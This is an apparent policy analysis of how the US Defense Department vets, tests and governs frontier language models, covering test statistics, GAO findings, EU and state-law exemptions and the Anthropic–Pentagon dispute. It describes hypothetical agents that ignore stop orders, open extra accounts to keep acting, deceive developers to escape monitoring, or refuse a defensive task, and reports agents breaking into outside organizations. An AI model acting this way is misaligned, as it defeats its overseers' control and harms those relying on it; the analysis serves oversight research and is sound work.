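Users may not notice some faults for months, so these are best found before users depend on the model. The Defense Department tests commercial models before approving them. It is hard to know how much these tests reveal about loss of control, because some of them check for other things and no results for the models on classified networks seem to be public.

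### From clearance to approval

Claude's route into military service is the best documented because of the lawsuit. The government vetted the company first. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets contractors, took 18 months to grant Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance. This kind of vetting examines who owns and runs a company and whether it can keep secrets. A developer may release several models in that time, and the clearance gives the department no information about how any of them behaves.

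In June 2025 the General Services Administration and the department authorized Claude for FedRAMP High and for Impact Levels 4 and 5. These are security authorizations, for which an assessor checks who can log in, whether the data are encrypted and how quickly the provider patches its servers. These checks don't measure whether a model follows its users' intentions. If an agent tried to open a second account to keep approving parts requests, good access controls might block it and good logs would record the attempt, but the assessor would have had no reason to ask whether the agent was inclined to try.

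Before each new Claude model goes into operational use, the cloud provider and the department test its security and evaluate its behavior. They send it prompts that imitate real work and compare its behavior with that of other models and of people. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these evaluations and only responds to the department's feedback. Amazon, the cloud provider that hosts Claude for the government, is not entirely neutral because it is also a large investor in Anthropic. The number of prompts used and the score a model needs don't seem to be public.

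Test results are more trustworthy when the developer isn't involved, but the developer may know best where to look for faults. In a January 2026 email, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the limits he wanted came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". One of the company's worries was that Claude, if used for surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. To catch this, a tester would have to compare what the model gathered with what the user asked for, because checking only whether the information was accurate would miss it.

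The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests some frontier models before release. Its predecessor signed voluntary agreements for this testing with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The developer can correct a fault that CAISI finds before either civilians or soldiers get the model. But if the developer then trains a variant for intelligence agencies, that variant needs its own test.

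| Step | Faults it can find | Faults it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting of the company | Foreign control, careless handling of secrets | Anything in the weights |
| Security authorization | Weak access controls, unencrypted data, unpatched servers | A model that acts against its users' intentions |
| Pre-release tests | Faults common to all later versions | Faults added by further training |
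| Tests by the cloud provider | Security holes and some bad behavior | Behavior with the department's own tools and data |
| Tests by the department | Bad answers to realistic prompts | Rare faults, and faults whose trigger nobody tried |
| Daily use | Faults that turn up in real work | Faults that nobody notices or reports |

### What a clean test proves

Suppose that testers send a model n prompts and see no serious fault. If the fault really occurs in a share p of answers, the chance of n clean answers in a row is

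(1 − p)ⁿ

This chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n. A much higher rate would probably have shown up in the test, but the test could easily have missed a lower one.

After 1,000 clean prompts, the fault could still occur in about one answer in 333. At that rate, an agent that reads 200 supply reports a day, like the one in the logistics headquarters, would make the mistake about every other day. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean prompts. If a person needs two minutes to judge each answer, that is 1,000 hours of work, or about half a year for one tester. Another model could grade the answers much faster, but it may overlook mistakes it would have made itself.

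The arithmetic also holds only if the test prompts resemble the real ones. A model that misbehaves only when prompts carry classification markings could pass 30,000 unmarked prompts and fail on its first day of real use. Testers therefore need realistic markings, the actual standing instructions and the same tools, on an isolated copy of the network.

Testing an agent requires more than checking its answers to prompts, because people lose control of an agent through its actions. Testers could order it to stop halfway through a job, after it has passed some of the work to other programs, and time how long the last action takes to end. This would test the permissions and the staff as much as the model. The department could repeat the test cheaply and without the developer's help.

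### Rules for weapons and for everything else

The department's best-known testing rule for autonomy is Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Engineers have to verify the hardware and software and test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get instructions from its operator. This comes close to a test for loss of control, since the standard is what the people in charge intended.

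The directive applies to weapons, so it doesn't cover most uses of a frontier model, such as drafting memos or routing supply trucks, even if the model sends the trucks down the wrong road. It's less clear whether the directive covers a model that helps staff pick out targets in Maven. The directive treats a weapon that identifies targets for a human operator as semi-autonomous, but Maven is software in a headquarters, and the weapon may be hundreds of miles away.

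Cyber capabilities are fully exempt. This gap matters because the agents that broke into outside organizations in the summer of 2026 were doing cybersecurity tests, and by January 2026 Anthropic's policy for the department's platform partners allowed offensive cyber operations.

For AI that isn't part of a weapon, the department relies mainly on an approach it calls Responsible AI, which is meant to speed up adoption by making AI systems safe and trustworthy. A 2021 memorandum set out its six "tenets", which include oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a report by the US public broadcaster NPR, Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review of the program, pointed out that a memorandum has less force than a department instruction. She said that people who build AI for the department understood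 that the tenets mattered, but that the tenets weren't rules.

The department's general testing policies have gaps too. In December 2025, GAO compared them with the methods of companies that bring complicated products to market quickly. Those companies involve testers early, test repeatedly during development and keep asking users for feedback. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that the department's policy for buying software included some of these practices, while its policies for major weapons and for rapid prototyping mostly did not. The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations.

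Repeated testing suits language models especially well because developers replace them often. The department could keep a bank of prompts and agent tasks, add a test for every fault anyone finds, and run the whole set on each new version. Keeping the tests secret would help, because developers can't train a model to pass a test they have never seen. The published blackmail scenarios, by contrast, had probably become too familiar to be informative.

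### GAO's survey of ten projects

The fullest public check on practice is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared on October 14, 2026. GAO chose ten parts of the department and asked each about one AI project. The ten were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three agencies that deal with intelligence, maps and satellite images, and weapons of mass destruction. Their projects included automatic target recognition and agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports the results:

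| Subject | Answers from the ten projects |
|---|---|
| Any step toward the governance tenet | 10 had taken at least one |
| Oversight bodies | 9 had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | 7 had taken steps to set them up |
| Operational risks | 6 had identified some; 4 had not |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 expected it; 3 didn't know |
| Requirements that matched the tenets | 4 had none |

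Testing is meant to find risks, so the four projects that had found none may deserve more attention than the six with known risks, unless the four were at an early stage, as Czyz said some of the projects were. The answers on monitoring matter more for loss of control, because tests will miss rare faults, and if nobody watches the outputs afterward, a fault can stay hidden until it does harm.

The survey can't be used to estimate how common any of this is. GAO warned that the ten projects don't represent the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and thought the real number was higher. The officials were also describing their own projects, and they filled in the survey between June 12 and August 14, 2025. GenAI.mil opened four months later, so their answers don't cover how the department tests Gemini or ChatGPT.

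Two of the written answers are more relevant to commercial models. An Air Force respondent said that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. A Marine Corps respondent said that Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an unsigned summary on an AI news website, reports both answers. If the Marine Corps answer is true more widely, staff have the least help with testing on classified networks, where faults are hardest to correct.

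#### The people who were supposed to help

The department's 2022 plan for putting Responsible AI into practice consisted of 64 pieces of work, 29 of which were still unfinished in April 2026. By February 2026, the CDAO's Responsible AI Division, which supports the plan, had filled three of its ten authorized posts. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), officials thought they were unlikely to fill the others while the CDAO was reorganizing.

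A council where parts of the department share problems and solutions didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials told GAO that other work, including guidance on generative AI, had kept it from meeting. Officials from four parts of the department said they had difficulties during those months that the council could have helped with. GAO conducted almost all of its survey during this gap, which may have made some of the answers worse than they would be now.

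Testing could continue despite the staff shortage because the armed services and agencies do most of it themselves, with guidance and tools from the division. The quality is probably uneven, with well-staffed commands testing thoroughly and smaller ones improvising. The department agreed to address the vacancies and give the council a charter, but it had done neither as of October 22, GAO confirmed to NPR.

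The CDAO's place in the department may matter as much as its size. It reported to the deputy secretary of defense until August 2025 and now reports to Emil Michael, who is also responsible for getting new models into use quickly. Michael has good reason to want models that work, but he also has deadlines, and the people who might ask him to wait work for him.

Civilian agencies face some of the same difficulties. In another review, GAO interviewed officials at the Defense Department and four civilian bodies, including Commerce and Veterans Affairs. The officials named early testing and continuous evaluation among the main challenges in buying AI.

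### Fewer testers and faster adoption

The department also has an independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, that checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a 76% cut in the office's authorized civilian posts, from 126 to 30, and ended its contractor support within seven days. He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

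By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 projects on the "middle tier" route, which the department uses to develop and field equipment quickly. Its staff warned that the military services could use such routes to avoid tests that the law requires. The staff have an interest in saying so, but the warning is plausible given how few of these projects the office oversees.

The cuts probably have little effect on GenAI.mil, an office tool that weapons testers would not usually examine. The cuts will matter more as models become part of weapons and command systems. A model could then have passed its own evaluation even though no independent office had tested the whole system in the field.

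The department wants new models sooner. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 9, 2026, calls for an "AI-first" force and aims to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. In a speech that month, he said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". On September 21, three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote that they were increasingly concerned that agencies had put fast adoption and experimentation ahead of effective governance.

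Hegseth's case for speed is stronger than his critics tend to allow. Delay can also make the department less safe, because staff keep using an older model whose faults may be well known and already corrected elsewhere. An adversary with better models could also gain an advantage in the meantime. But he treats misalignment as a fixed risk that the department can accept in return for speed. When an agent has permission to act, nobody knows how large that risk is until someone has tested the agent, and 30 days is a short time to judge 30,000 answers.

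So far the department has been much slower than that with some products. ChatGPT Mil took more than six months, though much of that time presumably went into building the environment, so later versions may arrive sooner.

### How a fault outlives its correction

A deployed copy of Claude is static, so a fault in its weights stays there until the department installs a new model. Michael had worried that Claude would "drift", getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data. An installed copy can't drift in that way, but changes around it can still cause errors. If a unit starts writing its reports in a new format, for example, the model may misread them more often.

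The need to replace the model creates a gap between the civilian and military versions. For example, a model might have a fault that makes it, in one case out of 50, finish work it has passed to another program before obeying an order to stop, instead of stopping at once.

| Date | Public service | Classified copy |
|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | Developer releases the model | Cloud provider starts its tests |
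| June 1 | In wide use | Department approves and installs the model |
| August 10 | A freight company reports the fault | Has the fault, which nobody has noticed |
| August 24 | Developer moves all customers to a corrected model | Still runs the old model |
| September 1 | Corrected model in use | Department receives the corrected model and starts its tests |
| November 15 | Corrected model in use | Department installs the corrected model |

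The classified network gets the corrected model 83 days after the public does. If staff there order agents to stop 20 times a month, they will give about 55 such orders during the gap, and one will probably fail. Meeting the strategy's 30-day goal would cut the orders given during the gap to 20 and the expected number of failures from 1.1 to 0.4. Faster adoption would make the classified copy safer, provided that the new model didn't introduce a worse fault.

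Correcting a specially trained variant takes even longer, because the developer has to either make the correction again in the variant or repeat the special training on the corrected model. The result may behave differently from the civilian version.

No public record seems to show how long such corrections take, but two related delays give some idea. Palantir and Anthropic announced in November 2024 that Claude 3 was available in a Level 6 environment, about eight months after its public release. In March 2026, the department told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and Michael estimated that about a tenth of the classified work was still on Claude after 189 days. Changing supplier is harder than installing a new version, so the second delay is closer to an upper limit.

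#### What the department can do in the meantime

The department can make the agents safer without waiting for new weights. On August 10 it could have taken away their permission to pass work to other programs, or required an officer's approval for each transfer. Administrators could do either in a day if they knew about the fault. They could also return to the previous model, though that would bring back any faults the newer one had corrected.

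This makes early notice more urgent than the correction. In the example, a call from the developer on August 10 would shorten the dangerous period far more than a faster test in October. The developer would need to reach someone in the government who knew which offices had the model and what permissions they had given it. GAO found that the department didn't have a complete count of its AI projects, so there may be no such person.

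A developer might also stop training after a serious incident to find out what went wrong. Static copies on government systems would keep working, but a faulty one would take longer to replace. If the developer also stopped its models from using tools on the developer's own servers, that halt would affect military customers only where the developer runs part of the service, so it could affect one office on a base and not another.

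### When the military finds the fault first

Now suppose an intelligence analyst notices the fault before the freight company does. She had an agent matching intercepted messages with ship movements and told it to stop, but it carried on. The messages, the ships' names and the fact that anyone was following the ships are all secret. Anthropic can't see prompts on the department's systems, so it won't learn of the fault unless someone reports it.

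The analyst can report the fault to a developer's employee who has the right clearance. Anthropic's facility clearance allows it to support classified projects, and OpenAI has said that engineers with clearances will work alongside its military users. But the employee can't take the messages back to an ordinary office or put them into the training data for a commercial model, so the people who could correct the fault may never see an example of it.

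The usual workaround would be to rebuild the example without the secrets. The analyst could replace the ships with delivery vans and the intercepts with customer emails, then check whether the agent still ignores the order to stop. If it does, a reviewer can release the harmless version for the developer to use. If the fault appears only with real markings or real intercepts, the rebuilt example won't reproduce it, and the developer will have little evidence beyond the analyst's account.

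There may also be a reason to keep the fault secret, because an enemy who knew that the agents sometimes ignored orders to stop could try to provoke this at a bad moment. But the freight company has the same model and remains exposed if nobody tells it about the fault. The US government has faced a similar choice for years with ordinary software. When its agencies find a flaw, they can either report it to the maker or keep it for their own hacking. The government published its rules for these decisions in 2017, but it designed them for security flaws, and an agent's tendency to finish a job after an order to stop may not count as one.

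Reporting rules for suppliers have a similar limit. Defense contractors generally have 72 hours after discovering a cyber incident that affects the department's information to report it. This rule would clearly cover a theft of data from a developer's servers, but probably not a model that drops warnings from its summaries, because nobody has broken into anything, even though the model could do more damage.

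A broader duty to report a model's dangerous behavior would close part of that gap, but it would apply only once somebody recognized the behavior. In the Hugging Face case, a 72-hour reporting period would have begun only when OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in, a week after the attack ended.

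## Where the law separates military from civilian use of the same model

California requires developers to report some cases in which people lose control of a model, but its law does not apply where it conflicts with a federal contract. Other AI rules also make exceptions for military work, but on different grounds. In the European Union, the exception depends on what a system is used for. In US federal guidance, it depends on the kind of computer system the model runs in. California's law covers the model itself, with exceptions for the federal government. One developer may therefore have to publish a safety report on one copy of a model but not on another.

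### The European exclusion

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI according to the risk it poses to people's health, safety and rights. According to *Article 2*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Act does not cover AI systems that organizations sell or use "with or without modification exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This applies to any type of organization, so a private contractor that uses AI to pick out tanks in satellite images for an army is exempt, but a defense ministry that uses a model to screen applicants for office jobs may not be.

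The Act's military exclusion covers only systems sold or used exclusively for military purposes. A company that sells one system to both armies and hospitals therefore has to follow the Act, although the armies' own military use remains exempt. The exclusion applies whether or not the model has been retrained, so an army that uses the unmodified public version only for military planning is as exempt as one that uses a special variant.

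Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives the reasons. The EU's founding treaty makes each member state responsible for its own national security, and Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* calls public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for military AI. That law governs how armies fight, but it has no detailed rules for testing a language model.

An article on the legal site Verfassungsblog argues that the exclusion departs from earlier case law, so a future ruling might narrow it. It also points out that national security is hard to separate from public security, which includes ordinary policing. If a police force and an intelligence service use the same model to sort tips about a planned bombing, the Act may cover the police but exempt the intelligence service.

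#### One base model in Europe and Virginia

The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. A developer that puts such a model on the EU market must document it, give information to the companies that build on it, and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce any risks that could affect the whole EU, and report serious incidents. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, lists loss of control as one of those risks.

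Suppose a US company sells its public model in Europe and retrains a copy for the Pentagon.

| Event | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A German hospital buys the public model | The developer has its duties for the model, and rules for AI systems may also apply |
| The Pentagon installs the retrained copy in Virginia | The Act probably doesn't reach this copy, because nobody has sold or used it in the EU |
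| Officers in Virginia send the copy's analysis to a US headquarters in Germany | Exempt, if the headquarters uses the analysis only for military purposes |
| The headquarters installs the copy for military planning | Exempt, for the same reason |
| A German rescue service starts using the copy | The Act applies to that use |

The Pentagon contract does not release the company from its duties for the public model. But tests of that model would not reveal a fault introduced by the Pentagon's retraining.

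It is unclear whether the duties for models apply when a developer supplies a model only to a European army. Article 2(3) excludes AI "systems" and doesn't mention models, so a lawyer could argue that they do, but the article's other language on respecting national security suggests the opposite. It is also unclear whether the Pentagon's copy is legally a separate model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a developer's later training as part of the same model's lifecycle. Another company that retrains the model generally becomes responsible for a new model only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

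The computing power used to retrain a model is a poor measure of how much its behavior has changed. GPT-4o became broadly malicious after further training on only 6,000 examples, a tiny amount compared with its original training. A European defense contractor could change an open model just as drastically without coming near the threshold.

### National security systems in the United States

US federal guidance on AI usually exempts "national security systems", a category defined in an information security law. The category covers computer systems that an agency or its contractor uses for intelligence, for codes and codebreaking related to national security, for commanding military forces, or as part of a weapon. It also covers systems that handle classified information and those critical to a military or intelligence mission. Routine administrative systems, such as those for payroll, logistics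 and personnel, do not count as critical to a mission.

The category of national security systems therefore includes some civilian agencies' systems, such as one that the FBI uses to catch spies, and normally excludes some military ones, such as one that the Army uses to pay its staff. Maven almost certainly qualifies. GenAI.mil is harder to place. Most of its known uses are administrative, but Level 5 clouds can also host unclassified national security systems.

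#### The rules for "unbiased" AI

The main federal rule for buying language models is memorandum M-26-04 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The memorandum covers the military departments, and it applies regardless of how an agency later modifies or uses the model. But its requirements "do not apply to national security systems", although OMB encourages agencies to follow them for those systems when practicable.

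The memorandum is about bias, but it could also help a buyer who is worried about loss of control. Agencies must ask for the developer's usage policy, a way to report bad outputs, and a model, system or data card, which typically summarizes the training, the known risks and the test results. They may also ask about filters, standing instructions and any changes a reseller has made. An agency could use the answers to work out how its version differs from the public one.

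However, OMB warns that an agency buying through another company, as users of Claude on Palantir's platform did, may not get the answers if the original developer is unwilling to help. Hickok (2026) criticizes the memorandum for letting suppliers evaluate their own models and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

The Defense Department turned these rules into contract language on October 20, 2026. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI* describes three attachments that help staff choose what to ask of suppliers and provide text for solicitations and contracts. A supplier has 15 business days to respond to a written notice that an output may break the rules. If it then refuses to correct the problem, the department has grounds to act under the contract. That deadline is reasonable for a dispute about a slanted summary, but it would be too slow for stopping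 an AI agent.

Purchasing staff can adapt the language to the complexity and risk of each purchase. Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, reports that officials could apply the broad wording unevenly and that it could deter smaller companies. It is also unclear whether the templates are meant for national security systems, a question that The Vanguard USA notes was left open in the first press report on the guidance. If the templates follow OMB's exemption for such systems, a supplier might have to document a model used to draft award citations but not one used to help pick out targets.

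#### What applies to the exempt systems

National security systems are exempt from OMB's rules but still subject to others. Vought refers agencies to the Defense Department's Responsible AI strategy, the intelligence agencies' ethics principles and Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. But the directive covers only weapons, and GAO found uneven use of the department's Responsible AI tenets.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered new rules for national security AI in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum requires this AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action. It calls for a policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, by September 3, and standard testing methods within 120 days, by October 3. The policy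 is supposed to be as consistent with the rules for other federal systems as is appropriate.

If the officials followed that instruction closely, a classified variant could face much the same checks as a civilian agency's model. It is not publicly clear whether they met either deadline, and the memorandum provides for a classified annex. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the new principles will probably become contract requirements, which would make them easier to enforce.

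Critics doubt that the new rules will restrain anyone. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy organization EPIC, accuses the administration of paying lip service to civil liberties. *Governance as a "Blocker"* criticizes the department's January 2026 AI strategy for letting a new Barrier Removal Board waive security authorizations and testing. On that view, officials can now negotiate oversight away. Waivers can be sensible when a rule is out of date, but a board named for removing barriers may be inclined to grant them.

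### State laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to the developer, whoever the customer is. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later training by the developer, so a government variant of a large enough base model is also covered. The developer must publish a report by the time it makes available a new model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The largest companies must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. Catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

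Nothing in this duty is limited to the public. A company "deploys" a model under the law when it makes the model available to any third party for use, which on its face includes the Pentagon. Several other clauses weaken the duty for government variants:

- Catastrophic risk excludes risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". According to a California Assembly analysis, this exemption came in through amendments to the bill.
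- Developers can black out details to protect national security, though they must explain the redaction as far as they can and keep the full text for five years.
- The law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body.
- Developers decide what counts as a substantial modification, and describe how they decide.

The federal exemption is hard to apply to loss of control because its wording can be read to include or exclude it. If an officer orders an attack and an AI agent helps carry it out, that is government activity, and the dispute would be about whether it was lawful. If the agent attacks something that nobody ordered it to attack, it is odd to call that government activity. A government lawyer could reply that the risk still came from the lawful decision to use the agent.

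The duty to report incidents may reach further into military use. Developers must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about any "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" within 15 days of discovering it. The definition of such an incident doesn't depend on catastrophic risk, so the exemption for federal activity doesn't obviously apply. If an agent kept sending out trucks after an officer had ordered it to stop, and a driver died, the developer might have to report it. The developer wouldn't have to report a loss of control that injured no one, such as an agent approving spare parts all night.

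The 15 days begin only when the developer discovers the incident, and with Claude Gov, Anthropic would have to rely on the department to report the incident to it. A federal contract could also forbid the report. Reportable incidents also include a model deceiving its *developer* to escape the developer's monitoring. That definition fits a model on the developer's own servers, but a copy installed for the government is more likely to deceive the officers who supervise it than its developer.

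The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is half a percent of the $200 million ceiling on each of the Pentagon's 2025 awards. A developer that had to choose between filing a state report and keeping a federal customer would have little financial reason to file the report.

New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). It uses the same computing threshold as California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that it also excludes the federal government's lawful activity from catastrophic risk and allows redactions for national security. According to IRMI, the law covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York". A variant trained in California and installed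 in Virginia could fall outside it, even if New Yorkers use the public version.

### Developers' safety frameworks

Large developers publish frameworks describing how they test for catastrophic risks and respond to them. These frameworks were voluntary until California required them. The law requires a framework that "applies to the large frontier developer's frontier models", with no exception for models made for government. A company that publishes a framework must also follow it.

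The law lets each company choose its tests and decide when a modified model needs new ones. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 covers new or updated deployments that might reach a dangerous level of capability when the company's existing safeguards don't address the risk. It doesn't automatically exempt deployments for government customers. But a variant with no new capabilities might not need a full new assessment, even if it refuses less often.

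Rules based on capability are better suited to the risk that a model will help someone make a weapon than to the risk that people will lose control of the model, because retraining can change how a model tends to behave without making it more capable.

Anthropic says it tested Claude Gov the same way as its other models. If so, it did more than a rule based only on capability would require.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

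There is a good reason for the exemptions. An enemy could learn from a detailed public report on a military variant which languages the model handles badly or how to stop it from following an order. It would also be unreasonable for a state official to delay a model that a commander needs. Defenders can add that officers and agency heads answer to the president and Congress for what they do with AI, and that GAO can examine projects the public can't see.

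These arguments support keeping details secret more strongly than they support having no independent test, because a tester with a security clearance can keep the results secret too. California already accepts confidential incident reports and exempts them from its public records law. A federal body could receive reports on government variants in the same way, including the results of identical tests on the public model and the variant.

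Even a short public statement would help. A developer could confirm that a variant exists, name its base model and say whether an independent tester has compared the two, without revealing what the variant does for its customer.

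## What the government can do to a developer

Few laws cover the military versions of a model, so much depends on what the government and the developer can get each other to accept. The Defense Department is a small customer of the frontier developers, but it has powers that other customers, such as banks and hospitals, lack. In early 2026 the government used or threatened to use several of those powers against Anthropic, and two courts have since disagreed about whether it acted lawfully.

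### How each instrument works

The government's most ordinary tool is the contract, which an agency can award, let lapse or end. An agency can change suppliers without making a finding about national security. The US District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that the Defense Department may choose any AI vendor it likes. But free speech law limits an agency's power to end a contract. If a contractor claims that an agency dropped it for speaking out on a public matter, a court weighs the contractor's right to speak against the agency's interest in getting its work done. At a hearing in the Anthropic case, the government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be illegal.

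The government also controls who may do classified work. Getting a facility clearance took Anthropic 18 months, so losing one would be a serious penalty. There is no sign that the government tried to revoke Anthropic's.

In an AI strategy issued on January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract through which the department buys AI services. A developer that signs the clause can't add its own prohibitions to those in the law. Suppose an agency lawfully buys Americans' location records from a data broker and uses a model to trace everyone who attended a protest. A developer whose contract banned mass surveillance could object, but one that had signed the clause could object only if the tracing itself was illegal.

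The Defense Production Act, a law from 1950, lets the president require companies to accept defense orders and fill them ahead of others. This is simple for steel, because the mill makes the same product and delivers it to a different customer first. The government could try to order an AI developer to supply its model without contractual limits, which would change only the terms of sale. But if the model itself refused a task, someone would have to retrain it, and ordering the developer to do so would mean ordering a different product, which is a much larger demand. The government has tested neither kind of order on Anthropic, since Hegseth only threatened to use the Act.

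A supply chain risk designation lets the government exclude a supplier on national security grounds. Congress created one version in 2010, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, because it worried that a global market in information technology had left military networks open to attack. The defense secretary can use it to keep a supplier out of systems for intelligence, command and weapons. Another version, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under that law, a company has 60 days to challenge its exclusion in the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

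According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, the government had never before publicly designated a company under the 2010 law. Its only public use of the 2018 law had been against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company with Russian ties, and covered only intelligence agencies' contracts.

The government can also put pressure on a developer through other contractors. Many companies that sell to the military buy AI for their own work, and most would give up one AI supplier sooner than lose the Pentagon as a customer. An informal threat can cover everything these companies do, not just the military work that a formal exclusion covers. It may succeed without legal force, because the Pentagon can quietly decline to give a company its next contract.

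### The two uses Anthropic refused

The dispute grew out of talks in the fall of 2025 about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use the model for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

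The company had different reasons for objecting to surveillance and autonomous warfare. It argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Officials who could once follow a few suspects might now follow everyone without breaking any law. For autonomous warfare, it said that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. A better model might remove this concern about reliability, but it would strengthen the objection to surveillance.

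Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so the department had reason to think that better test results would not resolve the dispute.

From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses. Amodei offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier. He also published an essay in January that called for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hegseth said publicly that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

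### From the ultimatum to the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. The only detailed account comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, and the government has not disputed it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

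| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 26 | Amodei says publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree |
| February 27, 3:47 p.m. | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for some to phase it out |
| February 27, about an hour later | Hegseth orders the designation and forbids military contractors "any commercial activity with Anthropic" |
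| March 2 | Michael sets out the risk in a four-page memorandum |
| March 3 | Hegseth signs the formal determinations |
| March 4 | Michael emails Anthropic that "we are very close here"; Anthropic receives notice of the designation |
| March 5 | The department's chief information officer gives offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products |

Agencies outside the dispute complied immediately. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its AI platform for federal staff, and the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced it was ending all use of Claude. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency told its teams to pause any work that used Claude.

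Hegseth's order to contractors went furthest. Read literally, it would have stopped Amazon, which sells cloud services to the military, from hosting Claude for anyone. The government's lawyers later conceded that no law supported this part of the order, but would not agree to let a court block it.

### The government's case

In March the Justice Department told the California court that Anthropic's terms of service had become unacceptable "for national security reasons", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Officials Fire Back at Anthropic Over AI Tool Ban* (2026). It argued in part that voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but not the head of a software company. On this view, a supplier that thinks the surveillance laws are too weak should ask Congress to change them.

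The part about reliability is more relevant to loss of control, as an invented example shows. A warship uses a model to help direct its defenses against incoming missiles, which arrive so fast that the crew has let the system fire without approval. The developer has trained the model never to take part in autonomous killing, and the model misclassifies the ship's defense as autonomous killing and doesn't fire. The crew can't retrain the model, and the company can't help in the seconds left. The crew has lost control of a system it depends on, even though the model is refusing as its developer trained it to. A language model would probably be too slow for this job, but the same could happen with one that picks out targets or plans a rescue.

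The D.C. Circuit accepted a version of this argument. As MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the department could reasonably worry that a critical defense system might "fail to engage". Restrictions in Claude had already stopped it from doing things government users asked for. There had also been a dispute about whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation.

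That dispute began when an Anthropic executive questioned the use in a conversation with one of the department's software suppliers. Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection, and there is no evidence that anyone at Anthropic tried to stop the use. But a commander can't tell from that assurance whether the company will object to the next operation.

Testing doesn't fully answer the worry, because even a long series of tests can miss a rare refusal. In California, however, Judge Rita Lin pointed out that the department had offered no evidence that its tests of new Claude models were inadequate.

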